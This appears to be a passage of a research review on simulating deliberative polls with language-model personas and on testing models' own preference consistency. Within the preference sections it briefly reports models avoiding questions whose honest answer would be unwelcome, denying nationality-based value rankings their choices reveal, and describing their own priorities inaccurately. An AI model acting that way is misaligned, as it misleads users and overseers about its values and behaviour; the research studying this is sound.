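Real deliberation is slow and expensive, so several researchers have proposed simulating parts of it. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for absent members of a group. They define a good representative as one that leads the group to an outcome that suits its members as well as the one they would have reached with the absent person present, even if it doesn't say what that person would have said.

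Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in Britain. In each discussion, three to five people wrote their opinions on a political question, and a model drafted a statement that all of them might accept. The people criticized the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models on some of these criticisms, then had them write criticisms in place of people who were not in the training data. The revised statements lost little or no estimated approval, even when models replaced the whole group, but they lost a good deal when the replacement models had not been trained on the criticisms.

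This is a favourable result for a narrow task. The representatives were given each person's written opinion and supplied only the criticism. Another model estimated how much the participants would have approved, and nobody measured whether anyone's view had changed. Jarrett and colleagues intend such representatives for simulation and do not advocate replacing people with them.

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, also want to keep the real deliberation. They would simulate a mini-public, a small group of residents who resemble the population, to test its rules before using them with real people. For example, organizers could compare ways of recruiting members, or see whether expert presentations make members too deferential. Novelli and colleagues suggest calibrating the simulation on a past event whose outcome is known.

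### Whether personas start where people start

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared 640 Korean personas with the respondents to two national surveys. Each persona had an age, sex, region, education level and short life story. The personas answered eight questions on the environment and the low birth rate, each a choice between two policies.

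Personas simulated with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol differed from the public by an average of 31 percentage points. Nearly all of them preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of survey respondents. Only 11% of the personas preferred tax benefits for families to cash support, compared with 56% of respondents. The other five models' personas differed from the public by between 23 and 31 points.

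The personas also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as older and younger people, GPT-6-sol matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times. For example, Koreans over 60 were slightly more likely than those under 30 to favour stricter environmental penalties, but the older personas were less likely than the younger ones to favour them.

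The personas also varied less than real people do, so a simulated crowd of this kind contains far fewer distinct opinions than its size suggests. The original surveys let people pick their first and second choices from a longer list. Two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, while two personas matched in the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time.

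With no persona description, the model's answers were 41 points from the public's. Adding four demographic facts reduced the gap to 30 points, but adding the life stories as well did not reduce it further (31 points).

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), Proma, Druckman and colleagues found a similar weakness in 12 openly available models that simulated 341 participants from an earlier experiment. They gave the models each participant's demographics and personality scores. The highest correlation between a model's initial ratings of political statements and the participants' ratings was 0.31.

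### The same briefing for people and personas

A persona with the wrong initial opinion could still respond to information as people do. Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using data from America in One Room, the 2019 poll of American voters. They made a persona for each of the 526 participants from 13 facts, such as party, age, income and state. GPT-5.1 answered 72 of the poll's questions as each persona, then answered them again with the poll's briefing material in the prompt. The second prompt did not contain the first answer.

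Wali and Tayyab distinguish four outcomes. In a match, the personas move in the same direction as people and by a similar amount. In an overshoot, they move in the same direction but much too far. In a reversal, they move in the opposite direction, and in rigidity they hardly move.

The most striking differences concerned hostility to the other party. Five questions asked how far participants agreed with statements about "those people", such as "They just don't know enough", on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change in agreement:

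| | Personas | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Their answers moved in the opposite direction from people's on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of the 47 about policy. With only five such questions, the difference is suggestive at best, and it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The last three models also answered only 20 of the 72 questions, with each model simulating 100 personas.

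A flaw in the scoring affects the size of the overshoots. Four of the five statements are criticisms, but the fifth grants that the other side has "good reasons", though there are better ones. Participants' agreement with the fifth statement rose by 1.01 points after the weekend, and Wali and Tayyab average this in as a rise in hostility. Reversing the sign for that statement changes the human figure from −0.21 to about −0.62, Gemini's from −1.36 to −1.31, and GPT-5.1's from +0.50 to +0.53. GPT-5.1 still moves the wrong way, but Gemini overshoots by a factor of about two, rather than the five to seven that Wali and Tayyab give for the three overshooting models.

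The results for individuals are arguably worse than those for the averages. When a participant and the matching GPT-5.1 persona both changed their answers, they moved in opposite directions about 53% of the time, roughly what chance would produce. The simulation was therefore almost no help in predicting which participants would soften.

### Irrelevant articles and partisan stereotypes

To find out what caused these changes, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared, and both its personas and Gemini's became less hostile by 0.75 points. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content makes GPT-5.1's personas more hostile.

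In the control, reading about pasta reduced the personas' hostility by more than a weekend of deliberation reduced people's. Some of the shift after any briefing may therefore come from adding text to the prompt, whatever the text is about. If we subtract the 0.75 points as we would a placebo effect, the political briefing moved Gemini's personas by −0.61 and GPT-5.1's by +1.25 on the original scoring. An experimenter who simulates Ruth reading about weekend work should also run a separate simulation in which she reads something irrelevant.

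Wali and Tayyab attribute the failures to "self-sycophancy", in which the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of to its user. A simulated Republican would then respond like a caricature of a Republican, whatever the briefing contains.

Wali and Tayyab tested this by naming the parties in the statements and leaving out the independents. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's partisans became more critical of the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), which fits the stereotype of a partisan. Gemini's became less critical of the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab call Gemini's pattern favouritism towards one's own party, but it looks more like the opposite, because most of the statements are criticisms. The stereotype explanation therefore fits GPT-5.1 better than Gemini. They accept that behaviour alone cannot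 establish what happens inside either model.

Naming the parties also reduced Gemini's shift among partisans from about −1.5 to −0.34. Because this small change in wording removed most of the overshoot, it is hard to treat the size of the shift as a stable property of the model.

The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because the participants questioned experts and argued with each other for a weekend, while the personas only read. Earlier polls suggest that information alone changes people little, so DeepSeek's near-zero change might be closer to how people respond to a briefing alone, although a model that hardly reacts to anything would produce the same figure. When Wali and Tayyab added a simulated discussion, GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled.

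### Debates and sealed monologues

Jang and colleagues examined whether personas influence each other. They put six Korean personas in each simulated room, three on each side of a question. Over three rounds, each persona read everything the others had said and added a few sentences. After each round, it answered the survey question privately.

Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides. On six of the seven questions where rooms could start evenly split, a clear majority formed. Two other models rated the speeches as respectful and increasingly responsive to previous speakers. Anyone reading the transcripts would probably conclude that the personas had persuaded each other.

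The researchers then reran the rooms as monologues, in which each persona spoke just as often but saw only its own earlier speeches. The results were almost the same. An average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol personas chose the environment over economic growth, both after debates and after monologues. The largest difference was on how to enforce environmental rules, the only question that had clearly divided the personas in the survey. An average of 2.50 favoured stronger penalties after debates, compared with 1.95 after monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference across questions was at most half a persona per room.

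Other personas made some difference to individual rooms. For GPT-6-sol, the difference between debates and monologues was about a third of a persona larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologues. But most of the movement occurred without an opponent. Asking the question again without any speeches changed 16% of answers and left the rooms close to an even split, so the movement seems to come mainly from the personas' own speeches.

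The simulation's design makes this less surprising. Later prompts leave out a persona's first survey answer, so the model has no record of which side the persona chose when it writes the persona's speech. It writes a plausible speech for someone of that description, and the next survey prompt includes that speech. An apparent change of mind may therefore be the second survey answer repeating the opinion in the speech, which is the first one the model has on record.

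Among personas who argued from their own survey answers, 40–49% changed sides, depending on the model. Adding a line to the first speaking prompt that stated which side the persona supported reduced this share to 0–15%, and to zero with GPT-6-sol. In a further test with GPT-6-sol, hiding a persona's own speeches from the survey prompt brought the share back up to 47%, while hiding an ally's speeches had no effect. Neither version resembles a real person, who can remember her opinion and still change it.

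The quality of the discussion did not predict whether participants changed their minds. Rooms in which nobody did scored at least as well for justification, respect and responsiveness as rooms in which nearly half did. Someone who scores simulated transcripts for good reasoning could therefore mistake participants with fixed positions for open-minded ones.

Rooms that began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly split also tended to end close together, but where they ended depended on the model. On housing support for families, evenly split rooms ended with 5.7 of six personas on one side with GPT-6-sol, and only 3.9 with GPT-4.1-mini. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a related effect in some model families, where the agents' opinions end up outside the range they started in. So although the similar endings seem to support the convergence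 hypothesis, they are better evidence about the model than about what the simulated people would conclude.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues also simulated South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on the two unfinished Shin-Kori reactors. Among the poll's participants who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the material and hearing presentations, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

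The percentages among panelists with an opinion stayed steady, but the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3% during deliberation. Support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% of the whole panel to about 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to about 39%. Deliberation mostly helped people make up their minds, and they split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided.

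The researchers built 498 personas from records of the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. They gave each persona the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion. The personas read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side:

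| | Start | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate, real first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
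| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

Initial support for resuming construction varied widely across the models. Reading the summaries reduced support in five of the six, whereas support in the real panel rose slightly. After the debate, a majority favored halting construction in every model. The monologues again gave similar results, within nine points of the debates.

Telling each persona the respondent's real first answer produced a majority for resuming in five of the six models. Jang and colleagues attribute this mostly to personas taking the side they are told to take. For many personas, that first answer conflicted with the opinion they had given after reading the summaries, and 88% to 100% of these personas ended on the side of the first answer. Respondents who were undecided at first had no side to restate, and they account for most of the change a simulation would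 have to predict.

Some results were better. When two groups in the real panel, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. When personas could reserve judgment, far fewer were undecided after the debate than before it, as in the real panel. However, the models' estimates of support within groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

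All six models had learned the real poll's result. The researchers reran the simulations with a fictional name for the reactors to see whether this knowledge had affected them. No model's result moved more than two points closer to the real panel's.

### The same argument from different sources

Jang and colleagues then held an argument constant and changed only its source. Each Shin-Kori persona received a statement that opposed its current position. The prompt attributed the statement to the persona's own last speech, to an expert, to another participant, or to nobody. The table shows how many personas switched to the side the statement supported:

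| Source given | GPT-6-sol | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The persona's own last speech | 93% | 81–93% |
| None | 75% | 36–91% |
| An expert | 34% | 15–76% |
| Another participant | 18% | 10–57% |

If the personas had responded only to reasons, the source of an argument would have made no difference. Some sensitivity to the source is reasonable, since an expert is more likely than a neighbour to be right about earthquake risk. But in every model, an argument was less convincing when it came from an expert than when it had no source, which is much harder to justify.

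When the prompt shows a persona arguing for halting construction, the model probably answers in favour of halting because the speech is evidence of the persona's view, not because the argument is persuasive. The test had no human participants, so it cannot establish how much people differ from the model, and people also discount arguments from speakers they distrust. But it shows that a simulated preference shift after an argument can depend more on how the transcript labels the argument than on its content.

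### Simulations that start from people's real opinions

The results are more favourable when the task is smaller and the model knows the person's initial opinion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain rated three proposals, including a universal basic income, on a five-point scale. They then read three Reddit comments on each proposal and rated it again. Six models predicted each participant's second rating from the first rating, the comments and a description of the participant.

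For five of the six models, the predictions were not detectably too high or too low overall. All six failed when they also had to predict the first rating. Information about demographics and personality had no consistent effect on accuracy.

Predictions can be unbiased overall and still be wrong about individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A forecast that nobody changes their mind would pass the same test if as many people moved up as down. The models' predictions missed individual ratings by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. The models also predicted changes more often than participants changed their ratings, but the predicted changes were smaller.

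The models also failed to predict which comments participants found convincing. Their rankings had almost no correlation with the participants' own (between −0.04 and 0.02), partly because participants disagreed with one another, which left little common ranking to predict. Even so, the models' unbiased averages are not evidence that they identified what changed people's minds.

Another difference appears in larger groups and longer conversations. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,832 Americans in 708 groups of four for *DEBATE*, a public benchmark for simulated discussions. Each participant privately rated a statement, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and privately rated it again. The topics ranged from euthanasia to whether the position of the planets at birth influences personality. The researchers built a digital twin of each participant and gave it the person's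 demographics, initial rating, reasons and first public post.

On the seven topics with a scientifically established answer, the simulated groups converged strongly, although the real groups hardly did. Errors also accumulated over the simulated conversations, as the models were closer to the participant's stance when they wrote only the next message in a real conversation than when they wrote the whole conversation.

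Over-convergence could mean that the twins are too easily persuaded. Proma and colleagues found signs of this in 11 of their 12 models, which moved towards other people's ratings more consistently than the human participants did. But Jang's monologues suggest that each twin may instead drift towards the same opinion on its own. Running the DEBATE simulations as monologues, with no twin seeing what the others say, would help to separate the two explanations.

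*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* also mentions a more successful system, OpinioNet, which modelled communities on social media. It was better at predicting how their opinions developed than three classical formulas in which people adjust their opinions towards those of others. This suggests that language models can improve on older simulations, though outperforming these formulas is a less demanding test than matching how a person actually changes their mind.

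### Longer sessions, richer personas and better models

The Shin-Kori personas had much less to deliberate with than the real panel. They received two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, roughly a paragraph, whereas the panel had study materials, presentations and three days with experts and moderators. This difference could explain why the personas' final opinions didn't match the panel's, but not why their initial opinions didn't match either, or why speaking alone had nearly the same effect as debating. Longer materials are easy to add to a prompt, so researchers could test this explanation directly.

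The personas also contained little detail, with five facts per person in the Shin-Kori study and 13 in Wali and Tayyab's. But the life stories in Jang's survey did not help, nor did the personality scores that Pohl and colleagues collected from the participants themselves, and the 500 answers behind each of Peng and colleagues' twins added little. The person's own opinion on the issue helped most. If researchers have to collect that opinion first, they still need the initial survey, and a simulation can replace only the deliberation.

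More capable models might simulate deliberation more accurately, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-6-sol was no closer to the Korean public than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Pohl and colleagues found that individual errors usually shrank as models in the same family got larger, but systematic bias did not track model size. Jang's personas and those in Wali and Tayyab's main tests could not reason before answering, so these results may underestimate what current models can do. When Wali and Tayyab had Gemini reason first, it no longer got the direction of any human change backwards, but it still overestimated their size.

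How a model is trained may matter more than its size. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, because it teaches the model to speak in one consistent voice. In their tests, models without this training predicted human dialogue more accurately and reproduced more of its variety. The tests did not cover changes of opinion. Pohl and colleagues compared versions of one model, OLMo 3, from different points in its later training and found no general trend in how well the versions simulated such changes.

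Training on real conversations is the most promising of these remedies. After Chuang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on some of the DEBATE conversations, its average error in stance on new topics fell from 1.68 to 1.36 points on a scale five points wide, and its simulated groups converged much less. Jarrett's representatives also improved with training. But both teams trained their models to write the next message as a person would, and Chuang and colleagues still found differences between simulated and real groups in how opinions changed. A model trained on private ratings from before and after deliberation would be a better test.

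A simulation that disagrees with the people it represents could still be right. A deliberative poll only approximates the ideal, so the panel may have been mistaken, and better-informed Koreans might have halted the reactors, as the personas did. But we would need some other reason to trust the simulations, and there is none here. The same summaries moved one model's personas towards resuming and the other five models' personas away from it, and a label could cancel the effect of an argument. These shifts look much more like artefacts of the prompt than better judgment.

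### Using simulations to find arguments

Jang and colleagues propose using simulated debates for a different purpose, to collect arguments for people to consider. Over three rounds, the average number of distinct reasons that a GPT-6-sol persona had given rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and 76% of the personas gave reasons for both sides. An argument about evacuation routes is worth considering even if the persona that produced it resembles no real Korean, because readers can check the facts and decide how much they matter.

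In *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025), Ma, Cao and colleagues argue more broadly that simulated people should be allowed to answer in their own words. Open questions in surveys bring up concerns that researchers did not anticipate and views that few people hold, and Ma and colleagues expect the same in simulations. They also suggest using simulated answers to find badly worded questions before a real survey. Of the 53 earlier simulation studies they checked, only 11 collected any free text.

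Neither paper shows that simulated arguments cover what real people would raise. The Korean personas gave similar survey answers, so hundreds of them might repeat a few familiar points and miss, for example, what a supplier near the plant knows about its own orders. Researchers could check this by counting how many of the arguments in transcripts of a real poll are missing from the simulation.

Using simulations to test the rules of deliberation, as Novelli and colleagues propose, is harder to defend at present. If personas reach nearly the same opinions whether or not they hear each other, researchers can learn little from them about how a rule for taking turns or mixing groups would affect people. Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small real poll first and giving matched personas the same briefing. They would reject a model whose personas change their opinions in the opposite direction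 from people on questions of identity, and scale down the predictions of a model that exaggerates the changes. Scaling could correct the average change but would not help predict which individuals change their minds.

Organizers of a deliberative poll could already use simulated debates in a more limited way. Before the citizens arrive, the organizers could search the transcripts for arguments missing from the briefing, check the facts behind them, and have the committee responsible for the briefing's balance decide which to add.

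## Tests of whether models' own preferences are consistent

Researchers can also test a language model's own preferences, without giving it a persona. They usually use "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, and leave open whether the model wants anything. Consistency suits these tests partly because it has exact mathematical definitions.

### Ranking outcomes on one scale

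Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. This rules out circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles, so a model that answered at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time.

Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so researchers record how often a model picks each option. They then look for a utility function, which gives every option a number so that the model tends to pick the option with the higher number. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, let the value of each option vary randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

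chance of picking A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of the area under the standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, which is 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 98% for 2. Suppose every variance is one half, so that the square root equals 1. If a model picks ice cream over pie 84% of the time and pie over cake 84% of the time, its choices fit averages of 2 for ice cream, 1 for pie and 0 for cake. With those averages, it should pick ice cream over cake 98% of the time. If it usually picks cake instead, no three averages fit, because ice cream would need a higher average than pie, pie a higher average than cake, and cake a higher average than ice cream.

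Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each selected pair 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and tested the fitted numbers on pairs they had held back. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the numbers predicted the preferred option in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for random answers. Preferences were circular less than 1% of the time in the largest models. The fit was also better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, which the researchers take as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow.

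A good fit shows that a model's preferences are consistent, but it doesn't show whether the ranking is a good one. When the researchers worked out how many lives in one group a model would trade for lives in another, the results favoured some nationalities, so the preferences were consistent but not impartial. The models denied any such ranking when asked directly.

The choices in these tests also had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models again had fewer circles in their preferences, and their preferences were stronger. Some of the preferences were not admirable. For example, all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. By the researchers' pooled estimate, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar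 harmless one only about 14% of the time.

### Value ladders

A utility function that fits 500 fixed outcomes may no longer fit when someone changes one of them slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 "value ladders" built from Mazeika's outcomes, each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. At the bottom of the happiness ladder, a human feels "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes. In the middle, the human is simply happy, and at the top, they feel happiness more intense than ever before.

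When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, such as mild and ordinary happiness, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time. A harder test compared all seven rungs with an outcome from outside the ladder, such as saving an alligator from death. As the happiness increases, a model should never become less likely to choose it over saving the alligator. But in an example from *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose it at two of the six steps, including the last. A model's preferences are circular if it prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, saving the alligator to ordinary happiness, and ordinary happiness to mild happiness.

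Across 16 versions of various models, the chance of choosing the ladder outcome never fell in 59.5% of these comparisons. The table shows this share for the six models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning before each answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
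| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. (None of these is now among the strongest models.)

The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% makes the models look worse than they are. One dip in six steps is enough to fail, so a model with an 8% chance of a dip at each step would pass only about 60% of the time. Most of the failures seem to be small departures from a steady trend, because a curve without reversals fitted the average comparison closely. But the test is lenient in one respect, since a model that always picks the alligator passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score but also some of the flattest curves, so it may have passed partly because improving the ladder outcome often made no difference to its choice.

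Even so, the failures vary by topic, so they are not just noise. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of comparisons on ladders about life and species but only 38% on ladders about personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, extra reasoning makes models more consistent mainly where people already agree.

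### Choices on a budget

Economists often test consistency with budgets, which show how much of one thing a person will give up for another. Suppose a shopper buys fruit on two days:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | 5 | 4 |

On Monday a shopper paid 5 for one apple and two pears, when two apples and one pear would have cost her 4. This suggests she prefers the fruit she bought. On Tuesday she paid 5 for two apples and one pear, when one apple and two pears would have cost her 4. If she likes having more fruit, no utility function can explain both purchases, because on at least one of the days she liked the cheaper fruit at least as much and could have spent the remaining 1 on more.

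A bundle of goods is directly revealed preferred to another if a shopper chose it when she could have afforded the other. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less than the chosen one. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from bundle X to bundle Y, then Y must not be directly and strictly revealed preferred to X. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of each good could have produced them.

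Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly choices break the axiom. To calculate it, we suppose the shopper had only a fraction *e* of the money she spent, so fewer alternatives count as affordable. If *e* is 0.9, she has 4.5 each day, and the other day's fruit still costs less than that, so the conflict remains. If *e* is 0.8, she has 4, exactly what the other day's fruit costs, so neither preference is strict and the conflict disappears. The index is the largest fraction at which the axiom holds, in this case 0.8.

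An index of 1 normally means full consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that choices can break the axiom and still have an index of 1 when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one, because the slightest cut in the budget removes the conflict.

Models choose very consistently in budget problems about money. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), four models had average consistency indices between 0.953 and 1.000 for choices involving risk, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 in experiments on people.

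Models do much worse on moral questions. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models to rate from 0 to 5 their agreement with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered freely once, then completed 160 rounds in which it had to choose one of 100 sets of answers. As with a budget, agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with others, at rates that changed from round to round.

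The indices ranged from about 0.17 to 0.42. They are not comparable with those for money, because the list of 100 may leave out the answers that a consistent model would choose. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 sets of random choices from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the random sets, compared with about two expected by chance. He concludes that these seven behave as if guided by approximately stable moral principles.

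Seror's other results cast doubt on this conclusion. For five other models, more than 95% of the random sets scored at least as high as the model did, and five is also more models than chance would predict. Something other than moral principles may be raising some scores and lowering others. Seror also estimated the ideal answers of the seven successful models and found them all close to the middle of the scale, roughly where random choices would put them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

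### Separating what a model believes from what it wants

A doctor who sends a patient home may think the disease is unlikely, or may not much mind missing it. To tell these explanations apart, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models two separate questions about each of many patients: how likely the patient was to have a certain disease, and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

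The researchers then looked for the costs of a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. Suppose the model puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the costs are 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0.5 for deferring. The expected cost is 0.8 for diagnosing the disease (80% of 1), 2 for ruling it out (20% of 10) and 0.5 for deferring, so a rational agent with these beliefs and costs would defer. The table shows how often each model made the same decision as such an agent:

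| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The costs that the models reported were a poor guide to their decisions, with an error rate of 42% to 76%. The comparison favors the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which makes their decisions easy to explain. Even so, the error rate for the reported costs is a good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own priorities.

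In the last column, the probability in the prompt was the model's own earlier estimate, so it added no information about the patient. Yet it made the models more decisive, as if they had become more averse to deferring. According to full-information theories, facts change what someone wants by correcting her beliefs about the options. In these models, restating a belief as a number changed the trade-off itself. An experimenter who gives a model a fact and sees its preference shift should therefore check whether the same shift occurs when the prompt restates something the model already believes.

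### Whether preferences affect effort

People usually try harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do too. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations as entries in a fictional competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The prompts were paired so that one offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third.

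Other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prompts. They preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could have done better, because entries written under an instruction to make a special effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. The writing models also took the sponsor into account, since entries written when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries whose prompts named no sponsor.

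Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, and reacted to the harmful causes only because they had been trained to avoid such things. But the result makes it hard to treat a fitted utility as evidence of a motive.

Preferences do show up in other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the tasks models choose match how motivated they say they are. However, a model that says it likes a task may partly be predicting how well it will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what was at stake. The evidence so far suggests that models' preferences predict their choices better than they predict their effort.

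### Whether consistency improves judgment

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue theoretically that it can. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a model would give all of them, with each answer serving as an example for the next.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering that breaking a promise to a friend for money is wrong. If it gives that answer, it has a 90% chance of saying that breaking a promise to a company for money is also wrong. The probability that it calls both wrong is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If it says the first is not wrong, it has an 80% chance of saying the same of the second, so the probability that it calls neither wrong is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. The two mixed pairs make up the remaining 14%, so calling both wrong is the most coherent pair of answers.

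With many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to check. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm picks one question at a time, draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. This resembles Rawls's procedure of adjusting principles and judgments to each other, and they present their theory as a way to make reflective equilibrium precise.

When a method learns from a few correct answers and many unanswered questions, countless sets of answers would fit the few that are known. One proof shows that, among methods that favour easily compressed sets, favouring those that are coherent according to a well-trained model gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. This helps explain why some models have become more accurate by making their answers agree, without any new feedback.

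The guarantee depends on the model's probabilities being close to those of the process that produces the correct answers. Ordinary text is a reasonable guide to that process for arithmetic or geography, but for moral questions it records what people have believed. A model trained only on the writings of slaveholders could give highly coherent answers that defend slavery, and more optimization would make those answers more coherent without correcting them.

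The theory also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't change the probability of a set of answers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only approximately for a model given examples in a prompt. Railton called much the same assumption a big "if".

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, provide an experimental warning. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could fulfil both of the duties in conflict. A small Google model, Gemma 4, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories. The same model then compared the answers in pairs for the quality of their arguments, and the training rewarded the winners. The researchers tested the model on other moral questions before and after:

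| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and depended less on the order of the options, but it was no better at judging. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, accepted questionable premises slightly more often, and understood fables slightly less well. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the most readily available premises, which are those in the user's message. Adding four worked examples to the untrained model's prompt had an even more uneven effect, reducing changes of verdict to 2.1% but raising acceptance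 of the user's framing to 29.0%.

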